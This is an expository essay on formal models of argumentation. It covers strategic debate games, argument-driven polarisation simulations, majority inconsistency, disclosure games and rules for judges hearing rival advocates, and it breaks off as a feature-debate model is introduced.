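By definition, valid arguments never exclude the truth. The difficulty is knowing whether an argument is valid. Handfield and colleagues count an argument as valid if it doesn't eliminate the true position. By this standard, "Ana took the train, so she bought a combined ticket" is valid simply because she did both, even if the station also sold other tickets. On the stricter definition, the conclusion must follow from the premises, so the argument also needs the premise that passengers could not travel without a combined ticket.

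Stating this premise makes the argument weaker. With a fourth sentence there are 16 positions. The short version of the argument rules out four of them, but the full version rules out only two, because a debater can now accept the sentence about the train and reject the one about the ticket by denying the new premise. Debaters who state all their premises therefore need many more arguments to narrow the choice. If they leave a false premise unstated and everyone accepts the argument, it may rule out the true position, and later arguments can then take the debaters further from it.

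The model also uses classical logic, in which a position that an argument has removed never comes back, whereas in everyday arguments new information can restore it. "Ana took the train, so she bought a ticket" is reasonable until someone mentions that she works for the railway and travels free. Handfield and colleagues acknowledge that real arguments often allow such exceptions, and adopt classical logic as a simplification. Classical logic suits mathematical proof better than medical diagnosis, where a new symptom can undermine a good inference.

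Debaters in the model only have to respect the arguments that someone has actually given. They need not foresee every consequence of their beliefs. But they must combine all those arguments without error and find the nearest tenable position. With 20 sentences, there are 1,048,576 positions to consider. Günth-Stiegeler needed a computer to calculate degrees of justification and notes that the task is far beyond human ability. People in a real debate can at best form a rough impression of which views are still tenable.

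Finally, nobody in the random debates selects arguments to suit their own side. Real advocates do, and they can mislead using only valid arguments. For example, "Not p, so r" and "r, so p" together prove p, the sentence that Ana took the train. A colleague who wants to hide the journey can leave these out and give only "p, so q" and "q, so not r", which leaves p with a degree of justification of 1/4.

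## How debaters choose which arguments to give

To study how the choice of arguments affects a debate, Betz gave his simulated debaters four strategies. They differ in whose beliefs supply the premises and in what the conclusion has to be. Kopecky (2022), in *Arguments as Drivers of Issue Polarisation in Debates Among Artificial Agents*, restates them as follows:

| Strategy | Premises | Conclusion |
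|---|---|---|
| Fortify | The speaker accepts them | The speaker accepts it |
| Attack | The speaker accepts them | The speaker accepts it and the opponent rejects it |
| Convert | The opponent accepts them | The speaker accepts it |
| Undercut | The opponent accepts them | The speaker accepts it and the opponent rejects it |

Suppose Cara rightly believes that Ana took the train, bought the combined ticket and did not drive. Her colleague Dev thinks that Ana bought the ticket but drove to the meeting instead of taking the train. If Cara fortifies her position with "Ana took the train, so she bought the ticket", Dev doesn't have to change his mind, because he already accepts the conclusion. If she attacks with "Ana took the train, so she didn't drive", he still doesn't have to, because he rejects the premise. But if she undercuts him with "Ana bought the ticket, so she didn't drive", he has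 to change his mind about something, because he accepts the premise and rejects the conclusion. Every undercut also fits the definition of convert, but convert allows conclusions that the opponent already believes.

An undercut always refutes the opponent, but an attack does so only if the opponent shares its premises. None of the four strategies can refute the speaker, who always believes the conclusion.

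In Kopecky's simulations, 50 debaters argued about 20 sentences until only about 16 of the million or so positions were still tenable. This took 91 arguments on average when everyone used undercut, 110 with convert, 126 with attack and 131 with fortify. Debaters also changed their positions most often under undercut. These simulations have no true position, so they measure how fast a strategy narrows the choice and not where the debaters end up. (The strategies also affect whether a group polarises, as Kopecky found in later work.)

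When all the arguments are valid, faster narrowing should usually help debaters reach the truth. But attack and undercut only work against an opponent who disagrees, so two debaters who agree on a falsehood can't use either. In Betz's simulations they then switch to random arguments and the debate continues, whereas two real people might well stop debating.

### Wanting the truth and disliking a change of mind

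Betz assigned the strategies to his debaters. Handfield and colleagues ask which strategies debaters would choose for themselves if they wanted true beliefs but disliked changing their minds.

Two debaters start from random positions, and a coin toss decides who speaks on each turn. A strategy combines a rule for the premises with a rule for the conclusion. The premise rule requires either that the speaker believes all the premises (S+), that the speaker disbelieves at least one (S−), that the opponent believes all of them (O+), or that the opponent disbelieves at least one (O−). The conclusion is a single sentence and follows one of the same four rules, which makes 16 strategies. Under S+S−, for instance, a debater argues from premises they believe to a conclusion they disbelieve. Fortify corresponds closely to S+S+ and convert to O+S+, but attack and undercut have no exact counterpart.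 A seventeenth strategy, Exit, ends the debate before anyone gives an argument.

If a strategy permits several valid arguments, the computer picks one at random, and if it permits none, the speaker passes. At the end each debater receives the payoff

u = w·v − d,

where v is the number of true beliefs the debater holds at the end, d is the number of times they changed their mind about a sentence, and w is the weight they place on truth. A debater with w = 3 would accept up to three changes of mind for one more true belief.

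In her first debate about Ana's journey, Cara ended with three true beliefs instead of two, but she changed her mind five times. Her payoff was 3w − 5, compared with 2w if she had refused to debate, so the debate was worthwhile for her only if w was greater than 5. An ideally considerate partner would have ruled out every other false position before refuting Cara's, and she would then have reached the truth with a single change of mind. None of the 17 strategies can choose arguments this precisely.

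Handfield and colleagues argue that some obstinacy is reasonable, because a debater who gives up a refuted position may land on a worse one.

For three sentences they calculate the results exactly. The state of a debate consists of the positions that are still tenable and the two that the debaters hold, which allows 2,816 states. A matrix M contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one turn, given the two strategies. If the debate continues after each turn with probability δ, the probabilities of the possible final states are

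y = (1 − δ) y(0) (I − δM)⁻¹,

where y(0) contains the probabilities of the starting states and I is the identity matrix. From y they obtain the expected number of true beliefs, and a similar sum gives the expected changes of mind. Four sentences already produce about 2.5 million states, so for larger debates they simulate at least 200,000 debates for each pair of strategies.

### Bold and cautious strategies

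Handfield and colleagues call S+S− and O+O− "bold". With valid arguments, accuracy tends to be highest when at least one debater uses a bold strategy. The three-sentence case shows why. Each argument uses two sentences as premises and the third as its conclusion, so it removes exactly one position. That position is always the speaker's own under S+S− and the opponent's under O+O−. If both debaters use S+S− and the debate is long enough, they will keep refuting themselves until both hold the truth and have no valid argument left.

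Fortify is one of the six "conservative" strategies, each of which is guaranteed to leave at least one debater's position intact. With three sentences, a fortifying argument can only remove a position that differs from the speaker's own on a single sentence. If both debaters fortify, neither can ever refute the other when they start out two or three sentences apart, and neither changes position when they start in full agreement. These cases make up five eighths of all starting pairs. In the remaining three eighths, one debater may have to change one belief. The two then either agree or differ on two sentences, and neither changes position again, however many valid arguments they exchange.

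Two further strategies, S−O+ and O−S+, never change anyone's mind. Handfield and colleagues group them with Exit as "refusenik" strategies and call the other six "compromising". Some compromising pairs reach the truth nearly as well as bold ones, and others do badly.

### Leaving the work to the other debater

Handfield and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither debater could do better by switching alone. The table lists the equilibria in which neither debater randomises, for δ = 0.8, which means four turns on average. The last column shows which pairs would give the debaters the highest combined payoff.

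| Weight on truth (w) | Equilibria | Best for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Both exit; or one exits and one uses S+S+ | Both S−O−; or both O−S− |
| 3.5 | Both exit; or S+S− with S+O+ | S−O− with O+O−; or O−S− with S+S− |
| 4.5 | Both exit; or S+S− with S+O+ | O+O− with O+S+; or S+S− with S+O+ |
| 9.5 | Both exit; or both S+S− | Both O+O−; or both S+S− |

"Both exit" is an equilibrium in every row because once one debater has left, the other's choice makes no difference. Handfield and colleagues therefore imagine a planner who steers the debaters to whichever equilibrium is best for finding the truth. At w = 2.5, even this planner can't get them to debate. They agree to disagree, and each holds the correct view on half of the sentences on average, as at the start.

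Refusal is easy to understand when there is a single refutation. If the first argument of a three-sentence debate refutes a debater's false position, the debater gains only 1/7 of a true belief on average and changes one belief to get it. The change is worthwhile only if w is greater than 7. In longer debates, it is worthwhile with less concern for truth, because each argument also removes a false position that the debaters might otherwise have moved to later.

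At w = 3.5 and 4.5, one debater uses S+S− and keeps refuting their own position, which removes false options for both. The other free-rides by using S+O+, arguing from their own beliefs to a conclusion the first debater accepts. This endangers the free-rider's position only if the two disagree about that conclusion. Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift. Each would rather shovel alone than stay stuck, but would much rather the other did it.

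The pair is a little less accurate than if both had used S+S−, but at w = 4.5 this lopsided arrangement gives the debaters one of the highest combined payoffs.

At w = 2.5 the debaters face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains by fortifying, whatever the other does, but if both fortify, both are worse off than if both had used S−O−, which can move only the opponent. At w = 9.5 such conflicts disappear, and it is an equilibrium for both debaters to refute themselves.

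### When caring more about truth makes both less accurate

Accuracy mostly rises with w, but Handfield and colleagues found a narrow range, between refusal and free-riding, where it falls. No pair of fixed strategies is stable in that range, so in equilibrium the debaters choose at random between strategies, as people do in rock, paper, scissors.

A smaller game shows how this can happen. Cara decides whether to test her view. Testing makes her change her mind once, which she would rather avoid. If Dev argues helpfully, she gains one true belief from the test, and if he stonewalls, she gains nothing. Dev prefers to stonewall when Cara tests and to help when she doesn't. No fixed pair of choices can last, because if Cara tests, Dev stonewalls, so Cara stops testing, so Dev helps, and then Cara wants to test again.

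Cara will randomise only if testing and not testing are equally good for her. If Dev helps with probability h, testing brings her hw − 1 more than not testing, so h must equal 1/w. Dev therefore helps half the time when w = 2 but only a quarter of the time when w = 4. Cara's chance of testing depends on Dev's payoffs, not hers, so if his stay the same, she tests equally often in both cases but finds the truth half as often when w = 4.

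Dev's motives haven't changed. If he still helped half the time, Cara, who is now keener, would test her view every time, and he would then do better by stonewalling. The same reasoning applies in the full model, where both debaters' concern for truth rises together and they have more strategies to choose from. Accuracy also drops if the planner picks the equilibrium with the best payoffs instead of the one best for truth.

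This result describes equilibria, in which debaters know each other's payoffs and randomise in the right proportions. People arguing about a meeting are unlikely to do this, so it would be rash to read the result as a forecast. It does show that recruiting members who care more about the truth doesn't guarantee a group better results.

### Mistaken arguments

So far the debaters could give only valid arguments. Handfield and colleagues also let them make mistakes, at a rate set by a parameter α between 0 and 1. If a strategy permits both valid and invalid arguments, the speaker is α times as likely to give any particular invalid argument as any particular valid one. If it permits only invalid arguments, the speaker gives one with probability α and otherwise passes. An invalid argument permanently removes the true position, so nobody can be right about everything after that.

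Errors hurt bold strategies most in long debates. With three sentences, a debater using S+S− always attacks their own position, so they can remove the truth only once they have found it. Suppose two such debaters have both reached the truth and α is 0.1. On each further turn, the speaker has a one in ten chance of arguing them both out of it, so the chance that they still hold it after seven turns is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Debaters with more cautious strategies often run out of arguments and stop, which in a long debate with errors keeps them from being argued out of whatever they have got right.

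When α is substantial, Exit is the best strategy over much of the range of debate lengths and truth weights. Debaters must care much more about the truth for arguing to be worth the risk. The same calculation gives real debaters a reason to end a discussion at some point, but they can't use it to decide when, because they can't tell whether they have reached the truth.

### How arguing for a side changes the advocate

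The debaters in these models change a belief only when an argument refutes it, but preparing a case also changes what human advocates believe. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random, so any difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance.

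After learning the motion and their side, the debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. They then answered a survey, debated for an hour and answered a second survey. In the surveys, they estimated how likely it was that a factual statement was true, when its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for example, the statement was that more than 35% of UK respondents in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area. They also estimated how likely the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the same motion, which measured their confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of a cash prize.

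Before anyone had spoken, the two sides were 7.2 percentage points apart in their factual beliefs and 5.9 points apart in their confidence. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Debaters had thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for an estimated 44% of the gap in confidence but only 14% of the gap in factual beliefs. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. Among more experienced debaters, the factual gap was less than half as large as among the others, but the confidence gap was about the same.

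After the debate the factual gap was 5.1 points. Only the two online competitions measured confidence both before and after, and there the confidence gap went from 6.9 to 7.9 points. Neither change was statistically significant. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that debating did not bring the sides together, but their estimate for factual beliefs is too imprecise to rule out either a large narrowing or a slight widening. The debaters had been listening, since they could name more arguments for the other side than before.

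The gap in factual beliefs between debaters whose politics favoured the motion and other debaters shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4. Many had just argued against their own politics. Perhaps an hour of debate reduces a bias as long as the debater isn't reinforcing it.

### Debaters who only want to win

An advocate before a judge may have no beliefs at stake. In one of the debates that Kovařík and Carey analyse, two debaters give numerical answers a₁ and a₂, and the judge arrives at an estimate f after hearing them. The first debater's reward is

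u₁ = |f − a₂| − |f − a₁|,

which is how much closer the estimate is to the first answer than to the second. The other debater receives the negative of this. If the answers are 0.7 and 0.2 and the judge settles on 0.6, the first debater gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The best plan for the first debater is to push the estimate as high as possible, and for the second to push it as low as possible. An estimate of 0.9 serves the first debater exactly as well as 0.7, even if 0.7 is the truth.

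Such debaters lose nothing by changing their minds and gain nothing from holding true beliefs. Handfield and colleagues' explanations for refusal, free-riding and the paradoxical drop in accuracy depend on these two motives, so they no longer apply. The debaters in their model could also cooperate because their interests always partly overlapped, but debaters have no reason to cooperate when one's gain is the other's loss.

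Arguments affect positions in the same way whatever the debaters' motives. Fortifying still leaves most opponents' positions untouched, undercutting still refutes them, and valid arguments never refute a true position. An advocate has no reason to use S+S−, because refuting your own case doesn't help you win. But refuting the opponent is also a bold strategy, and an advocate will do it gladly. Rivalry may therefore supply criticism that debaters who dislike changing their minds would each leave to the others. However, the judge has to take this criticism into account for it to help, because advocates who lose a point can go on arguing.

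Debaters may also give invalid arguments on purpose, whereas in the model these are accidents that happen at a fixed rate. A debater defending a false answer can never refute a fully truthful opponent with valid arguments, and so has a motive to use an invalid one whenever the judge might not notice.

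## Why groups that exchange arguments can still polarise or contradict themselves

A group of more than two people can split into clusters. Kopecky calls the group polarised if the members of each cluster agree more and more while the clusters move apart. People can also polarise by coming to dislike each other, but the simulations model only differences of opinion.

Kopecky measures polarisation using the distance between two debaters, defined as the share of sentences on which they disagree. Dispersion is how much these distances vary across all pairs. For two further measures, an algorithm sorts debaters with similar positions into groups. Group consensus is the average agreement within the groups. Group divergence is how much further debaters are, on average, from members of other groups than from members of their own, and it equals 1 if two unanimous camps disagree about everything.

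Kopecky applied these measures to the 50-person debates described earlier, in which everyone started with a random position and there were no camps. Arguing from the listener's beliefs instead of the speaker's own reduced polarisation but did not prevent it. By the end, average group divergence was 0.41 under attack and 0.39 under fortify, which take their premises from the speaker's beliefs. It was 0.31 under undercut and 0.29 under convert, which take their premises from the listener's. Divergence stayed below 0.2 in 16% of the convert debates but in only 0.8% of the attack debates. Consensus within the groups rose about equally under all four strategies.

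### How valid arguments can empty the middle

Suppose a town council is debating a bypass. Optimists believe that it would take traffic out of the centre and that the shops would survive it. Pessimists reject both claims, and other councillors accept one and reject the other. An optimist argues, "It would take traffic out of the centre, so the shops would survive, because shoppers like quiet streets." A pessimist argues, "It wouldn't take traffic out of the centre, so the shops wouldn't survive, because they would suffer years of roadworks for nothing."

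Each speaker argues from their own beliefs, and neither argument refutes anyone in either camp. But together the arguments rule out both mixed positions, so every councillor in the middle has to change one belief and join a camp. The council ends up with two camps that agree on nothing, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Both arguments are compatible with either camp being right, so they don't help the council choose between the camps.

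Now suppose an optimist had opened the debate with an argument from the pessimists' own premise: "Drivers will keep coming through the centre, so the shops will keep their customers." This argument rules out the pessimists' position, so each pessimist must accept one of the two sentences, and either change brings them closer to the optimists.

The same logic explains one of Kopecky's experiments, in which 25 debaters started with one position on all 20 sentences and the other 25 started with its exact opposite. Under the attack and fortify strategies, the two camps never moved. The speaker's camp accepts the conclusion of every such argument and the other camp rejects all its premises, so no argument can refute anyone. Under convert and undercut, an argument aimed at the other camp refutes all its members at once. If the argument has two premises, each member can reject the first premise,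 reject the second or accept the conclusion, and these revisions are equally small. Members of the camp therefore tend to end up with different positions, and each of these revisions brings a member closer to the opponents.

Kopecky (2023), in *Argumentation-induced rational issue polarisation*, used groups of 12, the size of a jury, and let them withhold judgement. They began with 15 sentences and added five more during the debate. Arguments again polarised groups that started with random opinions. Fortifying arguments even divided groups whose members initially agreed on 80% of the sentences. When Kopecky let debates continue until only one position was tenable, polarisation necessarily disappeared, but groups that fortified often stayed divided until almost the end. Some of the polarisation in these models is therefore temporary, though few real debates are likely to last long enough for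 it to disappear.

### Forgetting the reasons that don't fit

Kopecky's debaters remember every argument, but those in *Rational Social and Political Polarization* (Singer et al., 2019) have limited memories. Each debater stores a few reasons for or against a single claim. A reason is a number, positive if it supports the claim and negative if it counts against it, and a debater's opinion is the sum of their stored reasons. In the main experiment there were 500 reasons, and each debater could store only seven. Everyone could hear everyone else, but they had to forget an old reason whenever a new one came in.

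In Penn Today's *Polarization can happen even when rational people listen to each other*, Singer describes how the team compared three ways of forgetting. Groups did not polarise when members forgot reasons at random or forgot the least important ones. They tended to polarise when members first forgot reasons that conflicted with their current opinion.

A smaller case shows how this happens. Eva and Finn, two of the councillors, can each remember three reasons. Eva knows two reasons for the bypass and one against it. Finn knows two other reasons against it and one for it. All six are equally strong, so if Eva and Finn shared and remembered all six, they would both end up undecided. Suppose each tells the other the one reason that goes against their own view. Eva now has three reasons for the bypass and one against it, so she forgets the one against. Finn now has three against and one for,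 so he forgets the one for. From then on, each will forget any opposing reason as soon as they hear it, however often the other repeats it.

Singer and colleagues argue that this way of forgetting is rational for people with limited memories. Kopecky doubts this because the limit of about seven items comes from research on short-term memory, such as holding a phone number in mind, whereas people in a serious discussion also use what they learned years ago. They can also take notes, as jurors do. Another worry is that Eva's first reasons count twice, once in forming her opinion and again in deciding which later reasons she keeps. The model seems more convincing as an account of how well-meaning people forget the other side's case than as a defence of their forgetting it.

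Rational people can form factions even when their memory isn't limited. *Rational Factionalization for Agents with Probabilistically Related Beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) models ideally rational agents who see the same evidence but still split into factions, because their background beliefs affect what they infer from it.

### Who hears whom

None of these simulations includes a true answer that could draw people towards it. Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause added one in a model they published in 2006. Each person i holds an opinion xᵢ between 0 and 1 and listens only to people whose opinions lie within a distance ε of their own. The next opinion is

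xᵢ(t + 1) = αᵢT + (1 − αᵢ)mᵢ(t),

where T is the truth, mᵢ(t) is the average opinion of the people i listens to, including i, and αᵢ is the strength with which evidence pulls i towards the truth. Someone with αᵢ = 0 only averages opinions.

Suppose the bypass would in fact divert 80% of the traffic. Eva estimates 20%, Finn 30% and their colleague Gita 60%. Only Gita studies the traffic counts, with α = 0.5. If they listen only to people whose estimates are within 20 percentage points of their own, Eva and Finn settle on 25% and Gita approaches 80% alone. If they listen to people within 35 points, Finn listens to Gita from the start, his rising estimate raises Eva's, and all three approach 80%.

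But Gita can also learn too fast. If α is 0.9 and they still listen only to people whose estimates are within 35 points of their own, her estimate jumps to 76.5% after one round, while Finn's rises only to about 37%. He therefore stops listening to her, and he and Eva settle on about 31%. By responding better to the evidence, Gita has helped herself but left her colleagues further from the truth than if she had moved slowly.

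If everyone gives the evidence some weight, they all approach the truth, however few people they listen to. For example, if everyone's weight α is at least 0.1, the largest error in the group shrinks by at least 10% each round. The choice of whom to listen to therefore matters most for people who don't look at the evidence themselves.

Hegselmann and Krause assume the pull towards the truth. As Kopecky notes, they deliberately leave out the exchange of arguments, so their model can't show whether arguing would create that pull. Kopecky also describes a 2018 model by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which people ignore those they mistrust. In that model too, polarisation disappears if everyone listens to everyone.

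### What a split reveals about the truth

If two camps disagree about a factual sentence, at least one is wrong. Over many sentences, both will often be wrong about something.

When two equally large camps disagree about everything, their average accuracy is always 50%. If one camp is right about 17 of the 20 sentences, the other is right about three, so the group is on average no closer to the truth than if its members had guessed at random. One camp may still have learned a great deal, but an outsider can't tell which one from the split itself, since both positions are tenable and the members of both camps may have reasoned without error.

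Less polarisation isn't proof of progress either. Kopecky's simulations don't include a true position, so they can't show whether groups that argue from each other's beliefs are right more often. Kopecky doesn't think polarisation of this kind always calls for intervention, noting that geologists in the early twentieth century moved from polarisation to agreement as better data came in. That view seems right as long as the camps keep talking and someone keeps collecting data.

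The simulations show that rational people could polarise, but real people may polarise for other reasons. In *Polarization is not standard bayesian*, Dorst argues that people can often use where they live and whom they know to predict how their opinions will drift. A student may know which of two universities would make her more conservative. Standard Bayesian reasoning, in which people revise probabilities as evidence comes in, doesn't allow for predictable drift. A student who is sure she will be 90% confident of a claim next year should be 90% confident of it now. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that predictable drift can still be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how to respond to it.

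### When consensus depends on a mistake

In some groups, agreement is a sign of error. *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?* (Stein, Romeijn and Mäs, 2025) simulates groups of six whose members have conflicting interests but don't fully know them. Each group chooses among three options, such as three routes for the bypass. With full information, three members would prefer route A, the other three would prefer route B, and all six would rank route C second. Route C is worth 1 to each member, their favourite is worth 1 + d and their least favourite 1 − d, so d measures how far their interests diverge.

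The computer deals out 90 arguments at random, each supporting one route. Members then pass arguments to each other one at a time, and each receiver judges an argument by its value to their own side. The discussion ends if all six think the same route is best for them. Three of them are mistaken about their own interests if the group agrees on A or B, and all six are mistaken if it agrees on C.

Stein and colleagues compared two styles of argument. "Advocates" usually argue for the route they currently prefer. "Diplomats" do the same but never argue for the route their listener likes least. One might expect diplomats to agree more often, but this depended on d:

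| Divergence of interests | Advocates who reached consensus | Diplomats who reached consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Low (d = 0.2) | 95% of groups | 16% of groups |
| High (d = 0.6) | 8% of groups | 41% of groups |

When interests diverge only a little, the members' first impressions depend mostly on which arguments they happen to receive. If several members initially favour the same route, advocates spread the arguments for it until everyone is convinced. Diplomats withhold these arguments from anyone who ranks the route last, so those members are never persuaded. When interests diverge strongly, most members can tell from the start which route suits them. Advocates then reinforce the disagreement, while diplomats resort to arguments for C, which can lead everyone to think C is the best route.

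Neither style is generally better at revealing people's real interests. Stein and colleagues also decline to say whether mistaken agreement is worse than informed disagreement, since a town facing a flood may need a quick decision, whatever it is. Their result concerns questions of the form "what is best for me?", whose true answer differs from person to person. On a shared question of fact, full information would favour a single answer, and people could agree on it without anyone being mistaken.

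### Majorities that contradict themselves

A group that can't agree may take a vote. Suppose the council should build the bypass only if it would cut traffic (p) and the town can afford it (q). Three councillors vote on each sentence and on the two together:

| | p: it would cut traffic | q: the town can afford it | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Yes | No | No |
| Finn | No | Yes | No |
| Gita | Yes | Yes | Yes |
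| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". If the council votes only on p and q and draws the conclusion from the results, it will build the bypass against the judgement of two of its three members. If it votes only on the conclusion, it will turn the bypass down but be unable to give reasons that a majority accepts. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma.

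Which method finds the truth more often depends on whether the project is a good one. Suppose that each councillor has a 70% chance of being right about each of p and q, independently. If both sentences are true, voting on them separately leads to the right conclusion 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion directly. If only one is true, the bypass is a mistake, and voting on the conclusion is right more often, 89% of the time compared with 83%.

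Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent Belief Aggregation in Diverse and Polarised Groups*, examined how often such contradictions arise in larger groups. They generated sets of arguments about 20 sentences and drew groups of 51 people, each of whom held a tenable position. The groups voted on every sentence, and the computer checked whether the majority's position was tenable too. In one set of about 10,800 groups, Kopecky and Betz varied diversity, which is the chance that two members picked at random hold different types of opinion. In another set of about the same size, they varied polarisation, measured by dispersion. The table gives the share of groups with a consistent majority position:

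| Score | Groups scored for diversity | Groups scored for polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 82% | 28% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 29% | 79% |

Contradictions became steadily more common as diversity rose, but not as polarisation rose. Highly polarised groups were mostly consistent, while moderately polarised groups contradicted themselves about 70% of the time.

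Kopecky and Betz explain this by the size of the clusters. The members of a large cluster agree on many sentences, and if they outnumber everyone else, they decide the vote on all of those sentences. Since each member is consistent, the sentences they share are consistent too. In a diverse group, a different combination of people may form the majority on each sentence, as in the council's vote.

More arguments didn't solve the problem. When fewer positions were tenable, the most diverse groups contradicted themselves more often, because a majority position combined from many different views was less likely to match a tenable one. A group also can't count on discussion to make it less diverse, since Kopecky found in the dissertation that diversity stayed roughly the same through most of the simulated debates. Kopecky and Betz do not recommend choosing a less diverse group of experts, since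 the diversity may reflect what the evidence allows. They suggest that a diverse group could report several sets of recommendations, or only the part on which its majority is consistent.

If the arguments are valid, a contradictory majority position must contain at least one false sentence, but a consistent one can be further from the truth. If 26 people hold one position and 25 hold its exact opposite, the majority position will match the larger camp's on all 20 sentences. It will be consistent, but it will be wrong on every sentence if the smaller camp is right about all of them.

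## What a judge with limited attention can learn from rival advocates

A council that can't agree can also leave the decision to an outsider who hears both sides. The judge will rarely have time to hear all the evidence, and the advocates will choose which parts to present. What the judge learns therefore depends partly on what the judge infers from the evidence the advocates leave out.

### What an advocate's silence reveals

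Economists have studied advocates who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. Suppose Hana is thinking of buying a house, and the seller has a surveyor's report that grades it from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The seller can show the report or withhold it. If Hana knows that the report exists and that the seller wants a high price, she can treat silence as a grade of 1. A seller with a grade of 2 or higher will then show the report, because staying silent would make the house seem worse than it is. Economists call this unravelling.

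If Hana instead takes silence to mean an average grade of 3, sellers with a 1 or a 2 will say nothing and she will pay too much. Suppose a neighbour who wants to sell her a different house also has a copy of the report. The seller will show it to her if the grade is good, and the neighbour will if it is bad, so she learns the grade without having to think about anybody's motives.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed when a decision-maker needs such competition, assuming that the parties provide verifiable information. A strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need it. Competition is not generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision-maker. Two sellers in the same street, for example, would both like to hide that the street floods. But competition can reduce or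 remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings, the decision-maker needs both competition and scepticism.

In experiments, people are less sceptical than unravelling requires. Farina and Leccese (2025) report in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* that senders with a single fact to disclose often withhold bad news, and that receivers remain too optimistic about what they haven't seen. In their own experiment, senders disclosed more bad news when they had two facts to report instead of one. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, found that buyers only partly allowed for selective reporting, and that sellers disclosed more when they had competitors. In Sheth (2019), *Disclosure of information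 under competition*, competition also increased disclosure and left receivers better off, although they were no better at guessing what senders had withheld. Competition seems to have helped them by giving them more facts, as the neighbour did for Hana.

Judge-mediated debate makes the advocates' interests completely opposed, which favours a naive judge. But Hana had only one report to read. If an advocate has a hundred reports and time to show her only two, he can mislead her by choosing which two, even though he shows her as much as she has time to read.

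### Rules for hearing only two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked how a judge should run a debate when there is time for only some of the arguments. In one of their examples, two people argue over which of two television channels is better. An expert has named the better channel for each of the five weekdays, and the judge wants the channel that wins on most days. Both debaters know all five verdicts, but the judge can hear only two. Debaters cannot lie, and each may cite only verdicts in their own favour. The judge decides in advance which arguments will win.

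There are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of verdicts, and Glazer and Rubinstein count those in which the wrong channel wins. If the judge listens only to channel A's debater and lets A win by citing any two days on which it is better, A wrongly wins in the ten cases where it is better on exactly two days. The judge does better by accepting only two days from Monday to Wednesday, or Thursday and Friday together. A channel that is better on at least three days can always cite such a pair, and A wrongly wins only when its two better days are one of the four allowed pairs.

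If each debater cites one day at the same time, even the best rule makes the equivalent of five mistakes. If they speak in turn, the best rules make only three. One of them, with the aspects in Glazer and Rubinstein's model written as weekdays, is:

| The first debater cites | The second debater wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
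| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

The first debater wrongly wins when their channel is better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday. They wrongly lose when it is better only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. In every other case, the better channel wins.

Under this rule, neither Monday's verdict nor Wednesday's counts as an answer to the other, although the two are equally informative. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule treats some pair of arguments this way. The judge learns from the reply a debater failed to give as well as from the one they gave. People may already reason a little like this. About 69% of 58 students thought Wednesday was a better reply than Thursday to an argument about Tuesday, perhaps because skipping Wednesday seems to concede that its verdict favored the other side.

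That table would be impractical for a real debate, and simpler rules can lose debate's advantage over hearing one speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a debate about five cities, two of them in the Far East. If the second speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with the other one, and any other city with one outside the region, the judge makes seven mistakes. A judge who hears only one speaker, and requires two cities that are both in the Far East or both outside it, makes four.

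The judge can avoid mistakes altogether if debaters may make claims without proving them. The first debater names three days on which they say their channel is better, and the second wins only by showing that one of these claims is false. The judge has to check at most one verdict. A false claim doesn't help the first debater, because the second knows all the verdicts and will expose it.

### Learning how many cases each side has

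A few examples from each side can show a judge which side has more in total. In Heckett and Conitzer (2025), *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. One of two economists has 32 supporting cases and the other has eight. The politician doesn't know who has more and can check only four cases from each, which both can easily supply.

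The politician can learn more by asking for something arbitrary, such as cases from countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have such a case. In the full version, the politician considers every possible set of four cases and, for each economist separately, marks about 0.45% of the sets at random. A marked set beats an unmarked one, and coin tosses made in advance decide which marked set beats which. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets, of which about 162 are marked on average. The other can form only 70, and usually has no marked set. If the economists know the rule and each other's cases, the one with more cases wins at least 99.99% of the time.

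If the economists don't know each other's cases, the politician can rank all the sets at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with eight cases then wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%. If the politician had asked each economist for a single case, that probability would have been 8/40, or 20%.

Heckett and Conitzer's politician has to announce a rule that covers about 129 million combinations of economist and set, so their result is more a proof of what is possible than a practical proposal. They also show that deciding whether an error-free rule exists for a given debate is NP-complete, so probably no method can do it quickly for every large debate. The rule finds the side with more cases, which helps the politician only if that side is right.

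### A debate about features

Kovařík and Carey study a judge who updates on the evidence without using such rules. In their "feature debate", the world is a list of features w = (w₁, w₂, …), each a number between 0 and 1. The question has a true answer f(w), also between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

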